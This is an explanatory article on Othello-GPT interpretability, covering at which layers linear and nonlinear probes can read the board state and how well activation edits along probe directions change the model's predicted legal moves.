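# How Othello-GPT's board representation develops across layers, and whether probes find what the model uses

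## What is Othello-GPT, and what did Neel Nanda ask about its layers?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It learned only from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to find out whether such a network only memorises statistical regularities among moves or keeps track of the board position they lead to. They were able to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and Othello-GPT has since become a widely used test case in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside.

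The network processes each move in eight successive layers. The board may become readable at a different layer from the one where it affects the predicted moves. In a March 2023 blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda gave rough answers about where each happens and left the proper tests to others.

### The game

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Each new disc must form a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) with another disc of the player's own colour, with one or more opposing discs and no empty squares between them. All the discs in between then flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move passes, and when neither player can move, whoever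 has more discs wins.

Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns. In this notation, one of Black's four possible opening moves is C5. The white disc on D5 then lies between C5 and Black's disc on E5, so it turns black. Later in a game, a move can flip discs much further away. If Black holds A1 and White holds A2 to A7, a black disc on A8 flips all six white discs. A move can flip discs along several lines at once, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

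Some facts about a square are much harder to work out than others. A square outside the centre is empty if nobody has played there, so the network only has to check the move list. The colour of an occupied square depends on who played there and on every later capture that flipped its disc, and each of those captures depended on the colours of other squares at the time. The network needs both kinds of fact to predict legal moves.

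### The model

Othello-GPT has eight layers, or blocks, with eight attention heads each, and it represents every move as a vector of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves, so training did not reward good play. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers retrained the network without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. They also trained a version on about 112,000 games between human players, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. The name Othello-GPT usually refers to the version trained on random games.

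Each position in the move list has its own running vector, the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, which encodes the move and its place in the sequence. Every block then adds to it twice. First the attention heads bring in information from the vectors at earlier positions; then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of 2,048 neurons, processes the result at that position alone. Writing x(n) for the stream after block n:

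m = x(n−1) + attention(x(n−1))

x(n) = m + MLP(m)

After the last block, a linear map called the unembedding converts the stream into a score (logit) for each possible move. Because blocks add to the stream rather than replacing it, information from an early block can remain there to the end, even if no later block uses it.

### Why the network cannot update the board move by move

A programmer would track an Othello game one move at a time, applying each move to the stored board and saving the result. Othello-GPT can't do this over a whole game because it has only eight blocks, and each block can read earlier positions only in the state the previous block left them. If the board after move 20 were complete after block 5, block 6 could use it to work out the board after move 21, block 7 could do the same for move 22, and block 8, the last, for move 23. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point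 out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a network working this way would need as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60.

Othello-GPT must therefore compute the board for all positions in parallel, from partial results, within a fixed number of steps. Nanda put that number at five blocks and said he did not know how the network managed it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), an interim report from a training programme that Nanda ran, gives part of an answer. It presents evidence that the network uses many independent decision rules, each confined to a small part of the board, though jylin04 could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm. If the network works this way, it could compute some squares well before others, so the whole board need not appear at one layer.

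### Probes, and what they cannot show

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while the network stays frozen. For Othello-GPT, the input is the residual stream at one move and one depth, and the output is a probability for each possible state of each of the 64 squares. A linear probe calculates softmax(Wx), where x is the stream, W is a learned matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The matrix assigns each state of each square a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the further the stream extends along that direction, the higher the score for that state. A nonlinear probe adds a layer and calculates softmax(W₁ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra layer can combine several features of the stream into one that the stream doesn't represent linearly.

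An accurate probe is evidence that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it. Nanda describes several ways a probe can mislead. A powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves and calculate the board itself. Li and colleagues guarded against this by training the same kinds of probes on an untrained network, where the probes performed far worse. A linear probe can do much less calculation, but it might still pick up a by-product that no later block uses, or something that the network derived from the board at a later stage and that merely correlates with it.

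Researchers usually use an intervention to check whether the model uses what a probe finds. They change the activations partway through a run so that the probe decodes a different board, then let the network finish and see whether the predicted moves are legal on that board.

### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes that recovered the board with an error rate as low as 1.7%, while their linear probes never got below 20%. When they used the nonlinear probes to edit the network's activations, the predicted moves changed largely to match the altered board. They concluded that the network represents the board, uses that representation, and stores it in an essentially nonlinear form.

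The last of these conclusions troubled Nanda because it conflicted with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions, which later layers can pick out by matrix multiplication. He suspected that the nonlinear probe was computing the board state from simpler features. His clue was a neuron in block 6. With Black to play, it responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2; with White to play, it responded to the opposite colours. In both cases the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move, a pattern that makes a move on the next square of that diagonal legal.

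So the network seemed to represent whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than its colour. This makes sense for a model that predicts moves for both sides, since swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's. When Nanda relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, a linear probe came close to perfect accuracy. With black and white labels, the direction the probe has to find reverses sign every turn.

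Nanda got the core results in about 20 hours, and he openly describes the shortcuts he took. He trained his probe only on the stream after block 7, and left out the first and last five moves of each game. He made his edits earlier in the network, usually after block 5. For each edit, he reversed the sign of the stream's coordinate along one square's mine/yours direction and multiplied it by a factor that he varied between 0 and 16. The first few attempts all worked to some degree, but some needed tuning. Nanda called the edits "the weakest part of my investigation" because they were case studies without a systematic benchmark.

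### What the post left open

One question was where to train a probe. Nanda's probe, trained after block 7, also worked well after block 5, and less well after blocks 4 and 8. Training on late layers is risky because the residual stream there also contains what the network has computed from the board. Nanda found this problem with empty squares. Several neurons in block 5 each appeared to signal that one particular square was empty, which was odd because the network could have identified empty squares much earlier. The neurons' outputs matched the unembedding directions even more closely than the probe's directions for empty squares, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction). A move with a high score must be to an empty square, so the probe had probably learned to treat "this move is legal" as a sign that the square was empty.

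A probe can be highly accurate without finding the direction the network uses. Nanda guessed that a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the true one might still classify squares well. Correlations between squares can also raise a probe's accuracy. For example, a corner can be occupied only if a neighbouring square is, so a probe for the corner can gain accuracy from information about its neighbours. Nanda suggested penalising large probe weights more strongly, requiring directions to be at right angles to one another, and repeatedly probing whatever the previous probe had left over. He also suggested choosing the directions that work best in interventions. Unlike the other suggestions, this one judges a direction by whether the network uses it, rather than by whether a probe can read the board from it.

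Nanda also asked whether the model switches cleanly from computing the board to using it. If the first five blocks only computed the board and the last three only used it, there would be one obvious place to probe and edit. His own trials were evidence against such a clean split. One edit failed after block 5 but worked after block 4, while in other cases the computation seemed to continue past block 5. He thought each square might have its own switchover layer.

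Nanda proposed testing the interventions on Li and colleagues' benchmark of 1,000 positions reachable by legal play and 1,000 unreachable ones. He thought it might also be better to set the coordinate to a fixed size than to scale its existing value. He also recommended training a new model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout encourages redundancy, so editing one direction may leave a backup copy of the same information intact.

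### Layer numbering

Publications on Othello-GPT number its layers differently, and an off-by-one error matters when asking at which layer something happens. The clearest scale counts blocks from 1. "After block 1" means the residual stream once the first block has added its output, and "after block 8" means the stream that enters the unembedding. Li and colleagues' labels fit this scale, as do those in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), who trained their own versions of Othello-GPT in several sizes.

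Nanda counts layers from 0, so his "layer 4" is after block 5 and his "layer 6" is after block 7. He writes in one passage of his post that the board is complete by layer 4. In another, he regrets not having trained his probe on layer 6, "the point where the board state is fully computed", although he had trained it there. When a reader asked whether he meant layer 4, Nanda confirmed that "layer 6" was a typo. He therefore estimated that the board is complete after block 5.

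In the table of probe accuracies in Nanda and colleagues' paper, the mine/yours row almost certainly starts after block 1, while the black/white rows start at the embedding. The columns are labelled x⁰ to x⁷, and the text defines x⁰ as the embedding, before any block has run. But accuracy in the mine/yours row is already 90.9% at x⁰, which is implausible for a vector that encodes one move and its place in the game. Elsewhere in the paper, a probe at the embedding tells empty squares from occupied ones with only 76.8% accuracy, and telling three states apart should be harder than telling two. Hazineh and colleagues measured 90.8% after block 1, and their figures for the remaining blocks agree with the rest of the row to within 0.1 percentage points.

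| Source | Label for the stream after block n | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | xⁿ | x⁷ = after block 7 |
| Hazineh and colleagues | layer n | layer 7 = after block 7 |
| Nanda | layer n−1 | layer 4 = after block 5 |
| Nanda and colleagues, black/white rows | xⁿ | x⁰ = embedding |
| Nanda and colleagues, mine/yours row | xⁿ⁻¹ (inferred) | x⁰ = after block 1 |

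## At which layer can the board be read from the model's activations?

A linear probe that labels squares as mine, yours or empty gets about 91% of them right after block 1, 99% after block 5 and 99.5% after block 6, where accuracy levels off. The board therefore becomes readable gradually across layers. Probes can identify empty squares almost immediately, but they need several more blocks to reliably identify who owns each disc.

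### Accuracy by layer

The table shows the percentage of squares each probe classifies correctly on held-out games. Each row number identifies the block after which the researchers read the residual stream.

| Block | Linear, mine/yours/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, black/white/empty | Linear, black/white/empty, untrained network | Most likely colour, no network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
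| 1 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 61.8 |
| 3 | 97.1 | 95.2 | 75.7 | 72.4 | 61.8 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 75.7 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 61.8 |
| 6 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 61.8 |
| 7 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 61.8 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 71.1 | 61.8 |
| Source | Hazineh and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |

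Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-block model, while Li and colleagues used the original, but this makes little difference. On the original model, Li and colleagues' linear black/white probes score between 77% and 80%, and Nanda and colleagues' probes score about 75%. Both sets of scores hardly change with depth.

The last column is a baseline that ignores the network and predicts the most common state for each square and move number in 60,000 training games. The untrained network is a harder baseline to beat, because even random weights preserve some information about earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues report only 34–37% for a linear probe on an untrained network, far below Li and colleagues' 71–73%. The lower figure is about what random choice among three states would give. It is also below the roughly 47% from always predicting "empty", since an average of 30 of the 64 squares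 are empty over a full game. Li and colleagues' untrained-network result is therefore the better baseline.

Later studies agree on where accuracy levels off. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested mine/yours probes on 1,000 held-out games and measured 99.40% accuracy after block 6, 99.48% after block 7 and 99.43% after block 8. These differences are too small to favour any of the three layers. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier results as showing over 99% accuracy from the end of "layer four", which is block 5 when counting from 1. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello with different rules and again found that probes did worse on earlier layers.

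### Why black and white labels defeat a linear probe

The colour of a disc depends on whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. Let t be 1 when Black is to move and 0 when White is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and 0 for "yours".

| t (Black to move) | m (mine) | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black |
| 1 | 0 | white |
| 0 | 1 | white |
| 0 | 0 | black |

The disc is white exactly when t and m differ. This function is an exclusive-or, which no linear score can compute. Suppose a probe calculates at + bm + c and classifies the disc as black when the result is positive. The scores for the two black cases are a + b + c and c, which add up to a + b + 2c. The scores for the two white cases are a + c and b + c, which add up to the same number. No choice of a, b and c works, because the black sum would have to be positive and the white sum could not be.

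A nonlinear probe can avoid this problem with two hidden units. The sum ReLU(t + m − 1) + ReLU(1 − t − m) equals 1 in both black cases and 0 in both white ones. Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe worked in a similar way. He found that a linear probe does nearly perfectly with black/white labels when limited to positions where Black is to move, because black pieces then always belong to the player to move. A second probe for White's turns had nearly the same directions with the signs reversed.

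This also explains the 75% in the table. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 47% + 53%/2, or 73.5%. The linear black/white probe does hardly better at any layer, even though the information about ownership improves in later layers.

The exclusive-or may also explain why the nonlinear probe's accuracy drops to 95.4% after block 8 while the linear mine/yours probe's accuracy stays at 99.5%. The nonlinear probe needs information about whose turn it is to recover black and white, and this could be harder to read from the residual stream once no later block uses it.

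### Empty squares come first

The move list alone shows which squares are empty. Nanda guessed that the attention heads in block 1 detect this, and Nanda and colleagues found good evidence that they do.

They began with the network's weights. For each move, they multiplied its embedding by the matrices that a head in block 1 uses to copy information to later positions. This gives the vector the head writes when it attends to that move, which in effect marks the square as "played". They then compared this vector with the probe direction for "empty" on the same square. The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The probe's "empty" direction therefore means something close to "not played".

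Their second piece of evidence comes from a probe that only distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones. It was 76.8% accurate on the embedding and 98.9% accurate after the attention step of block 1, before that block's MLP.

After block 1, most of the mine/yours probe's mistakes are about who owns a disc. The probe gets about 9% of all squares wrong, and confusion between empty and occupied squares can explain only about one percentage point of this. Slightly more than half of the squares are occupied on average, so the probe must misjudge the owner of roughly one disc in six. After block 5, it misjudges fewer than one in fifty.

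*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) found a similar division between occupancy and ownership with another kind of probe, which learns one vector for each square and one for each state and scores every combination of the two. The probe reached 99% accuracy after block 7 with fewer parameters than an ordinary linear probe, but only if the vectors for the three states had at least two dimensions. One axis separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the two players. The exact geometry is not very informative, because when Cao and colleagues trained the same type of probe with different random seeds, the angle between the state vectors changed from 131° to 105° without any change in accuracy.

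### How ownership becomes readable

The network can work out who owns a disc by starting from who placed it. Many of its attention heads are suited to this because they attend only to one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues show heads that alternate between odd and even positions in the move list, so that they always attend to the moves of the player about to move, or always to the opponent's. When the researchers replaced A4 with another move in a set of games, different heads in block 1 responded depending on who had played A4.

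Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads of their eight-block model by what they attend to. Heads that attend to a single player's moves make up 62.5% of the heads in block 1, 75% in block 2 and almost all of those in blocks 3 and 4. The share is still 87% in blocks 5 and 6, but falls to 22% in block 7 and 27% in block 8, where many heads attend to the first or the latest move. The single-player heads in early blocks attend to moves from the whole game, while those in later blocks attend mostly to recent moves. Hazineh and colleagues infer from this that the network has largely worked out ownership by block 5. That fits the probe accuracies, although what a head attends to is only indirect evidence of what it computes.

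Knowing where discs were placed isn't enough to reconstruct the board, because later moves flip them. So Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to find the discs that the latest move had captured. Few squares flip on any one move, so a probe could have high accuracy without ever predicting a flip. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of real flips the probe finds with the share of its predicted flips that are real. The column labels are probably shifted by one block, as in their mine/yours results. If so, F1 rises from 75% after block 1 to 92% after block 3 and 95% after block 4, and peaks at 97% after block 6. Editing the activations along this "flipped" direction also changes the predicted moves.

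Since Othello-GPT can't apply these flips to a stored board one move at a time, it must combine flips from many moves within a few blocks. Nanda split up the contributions to the board in one game and found that the MLPs had little effect on the ownership of most squares but a strong effect on discs that the opponent had just taken. He suggested that MLPs detect captures and that attention heads then gather the results from different positions. Cao and colleagues describe a neuron from jylin04's work on heuristics that supports the idea that MLPs detect captures. This early MLP neuron fires after a capturing move and updates the board to flip the captured discs. It is still unclear how the network combines a long series of captures of the same disc.

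The board representation becomes clearer from block to block but keeps the same basic format. Nanda and colleagues found that probes from different layers have similar directions, which fits Nanda's earlier finding that a probe from block 7 also works after block 5. The predicted moves improve over the same blocks. Applying the unembedding directly to the activations after each block gives an illegal top prediction 21.5% of the time after block 1, 4.9% after block 5 and 0.1% after block 8. The network therefore starts preparing its output before the board representation is complete.

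### Corners, edges and the centre

Some squares should be easier to work out than others. A corner disc can't be flipped, so it still belongs to whoever placed it, and a single lookup in the move list is enough to determine its owner. Discs in the centre may be flipped many times.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for such differences with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a network's activations from a few active features, without board labels. They trained autoencoders on each block of their own Othello-GPT, using ten random seeds, and checked which squares the best features could classify. In block 1, these features were mostly about corners and edges. In blocks 2 to 4, they shifted towards the centre, although edges remained prominent. One would expect this order if the network starts with placement and adds captures later.

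Du and colleagues also report features for stability, mostly in blocks 2 to 4. A disc is stable if it can't be flipped for the rest of the game. This result is weaker because the features varied between the two seeds they compared, and they accept that "stability" might be a mixture of simpler edge and corner features. Their definition also ignores colour, counting any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable. A white disc on A2 therefore counts as stable beside a black disc on A1, even though Black can capture it by playing A3. A feature could match these labels by encoding only which squares are occupied.

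### How much of the score needs a computed board?

A probe can get many squares right without any information about captures, so even 99% accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this baseline by training classifiers on simple summaries of the move list. A probe on the activations has to score higher than these classifiers before its accuracy counts as evidence of further computation.

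Garg built up the floor in three steps, using random legal games:

- The move number and the position of the square give 62%.
- Adding whether the square was among the last four moves, who played there, and its distance from the latest move gives 66%.
- Adding whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago gives 80% for black/white labels and 81% for mine/yours.

The last of these is the board as it would look if no disc had ever flipped. It gets much of its accuracy from empty squares and is correct on about 65% of occupied squares.

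Garg's linear black/white probe scores 74.5%, which is below this floor. His linear mine/yours probe scores 98.6%. To compare them, he calculates how much of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy a probe closes:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The mine/yours probe closes 92% of the gap. A nonlinear black/white probe is 89% accurate and closes only 45%. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, much less data than earlier studies used, so his probes probably understate what is readable. He also gave a linear classifier both the placement summary and the network's activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 81% to 99% with mine/yours labels but did not raise it with black/white labels.

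These results suggest that the mine/yours probe doesn't read placement alone. But the floor ignores captures, and Garg notes that a summary with rough rules for guessing flips would score higher. Results from the small models of Hazineh and colleagues suggest how much higher. A probe on a one-block model scores about 90%, much the same as a probe after the first block of their four- and eight-block models. The smallest model, with one block and one attention head, predicts legal moves about 95% of the time, although editing the board representation in one-block models has little effect on their predictions.

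One block can't follow a long chain of captures, so a probe must be able to reach 90% using something much simpler than a full calculation of the board. The first block accounts for about half of the improvement over Garg's floor of 81%. The evidence for a more thorough calculation is the remaining nine or ten percentage points, nearly all of which the network gains between blocks 2 and 6.

### Whole boards and late positions

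Accuracy per square also overstates how much of the board can be read correctly at once. A legal move may depend on a disc at the far end of a line, so a single wrong square can matter. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy per square would give a fully correct board with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. The probability would be 73% at 99.5% accuracy and 0.2% at the 90.8% found after block 1.

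Real errors are not independent, because one capture can flip six discs, and a mistake about that capture can make a whole line of squares wrong. Clustered errors fall on fewer boards, so more boards are fully correct than calculated. Clustering does not change the average number of wrong squares, which is about six per board after block 1 and one for every three boards after block 6.

Nanda and colleagues found that probe accuracy also drops towards the end of the game, and that more of the late positions have no layer at which the probe gets all 64 squares right. Some decline is expected, because empty squares are easy to classify and fewer of them remain. The board has 14 discs after move 10 and 54 after move 50, so the number of wrong squares would almost quadruple even if the probe misjudged the same share of discs at both points.

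Nanda and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Late in the game, the network may be able to predict legal moves by simpler methods that depend less on an exact board. In some late positions, the predicted moves are correct at an earlier layer than the board is. Alternatively, the network may have difficulty calculating the board after so many captures and use other methods for that reason. Their measurements do not show which explanation is right.

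## Do edits along the probe directions change the predicted moves as expected?

Edits along the probe directions change the predicted moves as expected in at least 95% of test cases. When Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of one disc by adding a probe direction to the residual stream, the predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors measured against the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The network therefore uses something that the probe directions capture. The result is weaker evidence that it uses exactly these directions, because an edit can succeed along a direction that only partly matches the network's own.

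### Three ways to edit the board

A nonlinear probe has no single direction for "black disc on D5", so Li and colleagues used gradient descent to find suitable activations. They kept the probe p fixed and repeatedly adjusted the stream x to reduce a loss L, which measures how far the probe's output is from the target board B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here α sets the size of each step. They edited only the stream at the latest move, where the network predicts the next move. A single edit was unlikely to be enough, because later blocks still receive information about the original board. In one example, the block after the first edit restored the disc's old colour. They therefore repeated the edit after every later block, and the network eventually stopped reversing it.

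A gradient step can also change squares that the researchers meant to leave alone. They added a penalty for such changes, but it didn't clearly help. In one setting, the average number of errors was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with nine penalty strengths.

Nanda reversed and rescaled a single coordinate at a single layer. If d is a vector of length 1 along the square's mine/yours direction and s is the scaling factor, his edit is:

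x′ = x − (1 + s)(x·d)d

With s = 1, the coordinate x·d changes sign but keeps its magnitude. The size of the edit therefore depends on how strongly the stream already represented the disc's owner, which may be why Nanda had to adjust s from case to case.

After his edits, the newly legal moves usually scored somewhat lower than the moves that were legal all along. In the unedited games he looked at, legal moves had log-probabilities of around −2 (about 14%) and illegal moves around −11 (about 0.002%). He argued that even an increase from −11 to −4 would be a major effect, although it would give the move a probability of only about 2%. Flipping two discs at once, F5 and F6, had a weaker and more fragile effect.

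Nanda and colleagues simplified the method further. They added a multiple of the probe direction p for the desired state (mine, yours or empty) at every layer:

x′ = x + αp

This is close to what gradient descent would do with a linear probe. If the probe assigns a probability near 1 to a disc being "yours" and the target is "mine", the first gradient step adds a multiple of the "mine" direction and subtracts the same multiple of the "yours" direction. With a nonlinear probe, the gradient depends on the current activations, so researchers have to recalculate it at every step.

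### How the benchmark counts errors

Each case in Li and colleagues' benchmark consists of an unfinished game, a square and a new state for that square. If the edited board has N legal moves, the researchers take the network's N highest-scoring moves. They add the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves that are missing.

Suppose Black has opened with C5, capturing D5. White is to move, so White's discs are "mine" and Black's are "yours". All other squares are empty.

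| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | | yours | |
| D | yours | yours | |
| E | mine | yours | |

Suppose an edit changes D5 to "mine". The legal moves should then change as follows, with the captured disc in brackets:

| Move | Original board | Edited board |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | legal (D4) | legal (D4) |
| E6 | legal (E5) | legal (E5) |
| C6 | legal (D5) | illegal |
| B5 | illegal | legal (C5) |
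| D3 | illegal | legal (D4) |
| F5 | illegal | legal (E5) |

This edited board can't occur in a real game, because Black's first move always captures a disc. Half of the boards in Li and colleagues' benchmark are unreachable like this one, to test whether edits still work on boards very different from any in the network's training games.

The edited board has five legal moves. Without an edit, the network's top five would be C4, C6, E6 and two moves that are illegal on the original board. If neither of those two is B5, D3 or F5, the list includes three moves that are illegal on the edited board and omits three that are legal. The null intervention then has six errors, although only four moves have changed status. The same effect probably explains why the null intervention averages 2.68 errors on the reachable boards, although Li and colleagues report that an edit changes the set of legal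 moves by an average of only 2.12 squares.

Each wrong move counts as two errors, because both lists have N moves and every illegal move takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.10 errors over 1,000 cases therefore means 100 errors, or 50 wrong moves. At most 50 cases (5%) contain a mistake, and fewer do if some contain several.

The error count doesn't measure how probable each move is. A newly legal move with a probability of 2% counts as correct if every illegal move scores lower, so a low error count is compatible with the weak scores that Nanda saw. Li and colleagues also compared the network's probabilities with an equal split among the legal moves and found a similar trend.

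### Flipping, erasing and undoing a capture

Li and colleagues used both halves of their benchmark to measure how well the gradient method changes a disc's colour. The other results in the table come from Nanda and colleagues.

| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with edit | Cases with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change colour, gradient method, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | at most 6% |
| Change colour, gradient method, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | at most 3% |
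| Change owner, adding a linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 | at most 5% |
| Erase a disc, gradient method | 2.73 | 0.11 | at most 5.5% |
| Undo a capture, subtracting "flipped" | 1.69 | 0.49 | at most 24% |

The difference between 0.12 and 0.10 is ten wrong moves in 1,000 cases, so simple addition works about as well as gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction and found the two methods equally effective for this.

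To undo a capture, the researchers picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the probe direction for "flipped" on that square. The predicted moves should then fit a board where the disc had kept its old colour. The edit removed 71% of the errors, while changing a disc's owner directly removed 96%. The first edit possibly removed fewer because the network has already used the capture to update the disc's owner, and subtracting "flipped" doesn't reverse that update.

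The result is also weaker evidence for a separate "flipped" feature than it seems. A disc that has just been captured always belongs to the player who made the last move, so it is "yours" from the next player's point of view. The "flipped" probe could therefore have learned a direction that overlaps with "yours". If so, subtracting that direction would partly be an ordinary edit to the disc's owner.

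### One edit can change two squares

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new network of the same size on 5 million random games and edited it by adding probe directions after a single block. In one example, he changed the owners of two discs after block 4. The network stopped predicting the moves that had become illegal and gave the newly legal moves about the same probability as the other legal moves. Edits that placed a disc on an empty square could work almost as well, even though the network had never been trained on a game where an occupied square was missing from the move list.

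In another failed edit, Baldwin changed A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. According to the probe, B2 also turned black, and the network gave the legal move B4 a low probability. The predictions were wrong for the intended board but consistent with the board decoded by the probe after the edit.

This happened because the two directions overlap. Adding a vector of length α along one direction changes the coordinate along another by α cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the change is zero if they are at right angles. Baldwin found that the directions for adjacent squares tend to be more similar than those for distant ones, so a large edit along A1's direction also shifts the coordinate for B2. More careful tuning could probably fix this one case, but Baldwin considered it unworkable for ten or more discs at once. Baldwin also tried replacing the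 whole board in a single step.

Baldwin offers two explanations. The network may store neighbouring squares along overlapping directions. Or it may store them along separate directions, and the probe may mix them because neighbouring discs often have the same owner, so B2 helps to predict A1.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that both may be true. The square vectors in their tensor product probe are more similar for squares that are close together on the same row, column or diagonal. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounts for 54% of the variation in similarity. The researchers then replaced Othello-GPT's activations with artificial ones that gave every combination of square and state its own random vector. These vectors hardly overlap, yet distance still accounted for 24% of the variation. This part must come from the probe and from correlations between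 squares on real boards. When the researchers also removed those correlations by filling the squares at random, distance accounted for only 3%. The higher percentage for the real network suggests that Othello-GPT adds some overlap of its own. However, these results are for the square vectors of a tensor product probe, not the linear directions that Baldwin added.

### Building directions from squares and colours

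An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. Lee and colleagues tested whether these directions have common components. Their probe first converts the stream into a matrix B, then calculates the score for state c on square s as:

score = rₛᵀ B f꜀

The vector rₛ stands for the square and f꜀ for its state, and all squares share the same three state vectors. To change a disc's owner, the researchers replace the old state vector with the new one in that square's contribution to B, then calculate what change to the stream would produce this change in B.

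The researchers could also calculate a linear direction for each square and state from the parts of the tensor product probe. With 64 numbers per square, these directions matched those of a separately trained linear probe almost perfectly. This is expected, because a probe of this size can store every linear direction in another form. A probe with 56 numbers per square is too small to do this, but the match remained close. A version with 52 numbers per square has 58% of the linear probe's parameters. When the researchers compressed the linear probe to the same size by a standard method that ignores squares and colours, its accuracy fell from 99% to 85%.

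In 1,000 test cases, edits with the tensor product probe left almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several squares at once. They chose only edits that changed the set of legal moves, and they counted a move as predicted if its probability was above 1%, so a newly legal move had to pass that threshold, not just outrank the illegal moves. But they tried ten edit strengths per square in each test case, or 100 combinations for two squares. The low error therefore shows that some strength works in nearly every case, but it doesn't show that a single setting works for all of them.

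Ordinary linear directions did equally well in this test, including in edits to several squares at once. Editing therefore can't show whether the network builds its board from separate square and colour components, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### Can an edit bypass the board?

An edit may also change the predictions without any later block using the board, because the added vector αp can remain in the stream until the unembedding. If u is the unembedding direction for a move, the edit directly adds α(u·p) to that move's score, ignoring the rescaling of the stream just before the unembedding. If p and u point in similar directions, the score rises even if no later block uses p.

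This problem is most likely to affect the "empty" directions because, as Nanda found, they overlap with the unembedding. He suggested that the network might have learned to align the two because only moves to empty squares can be legal. In that case, the direct effect would be part of how the network normally uses the information.

But the direct effect can't explain the results for erasing. If erasing a disc only raised the score of a move to that square, it could add at most one missing legal move to the list and push out one illegal move, removing at most two errors per case. Of the average 2.73 errors without an edit, at least 0.73 would remain. The gradient method leaves an average of 0.11 errors, and the linear method works about as well.

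A direct effect is even less likely to explain the results when an edit changes a disc's owner. It would raise or lower the scores of the same moves on every board, but the correct change depends on the other discs. In the example above, changing D5 makes B5 legal only because Black has a disc on C5, so some later block has to combine the edited disc with its surroundings. A direct effect could still contribute in common patterns. For example, a move to the corner A1 often captures an opposing disc on B2, so the direction for that disc might overlap with the unembedding direction for A1. Researchers could measure this contribution by subtracting the added vector just before the unembedding.

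### How exact does the direction have to be?

The direction of an edit matters. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) removed pieces from the board representation of a chess-playing network. The network then gave 88% of its probability to legal moves on the edited board when the edits used linear probes, but only 41% when they used sparse autoencoders, about the same as with no edit. Edits with random vectors of the same length left the network's top prediction unchanged in almost 99% of cases.

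An edit can change the predicted moves as expected even if its direction is only approximately right. *MetaOthello* tested this on networks that each learned two games with different rules. In one variant, DelFlank, players remove captured discs instead of flipping them, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. The probe directions for standard Othello and DelFlank had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. Yet edits along the standard Othello directions changed the predicted moves in DelFlank nearly as well as edits along DelFlank's own directions.

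The researchers conclude that the network uses largely the same board representation for both games. Their result also shows that an edit with an adjustable strength can succeed with a direction that is well off the network's own. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.67, a push of length α moves the stream by 0.67α along the network's direction. Making the push one and a half times as long makes up the difference, provided that the part perpendicular to that direction does little harm.

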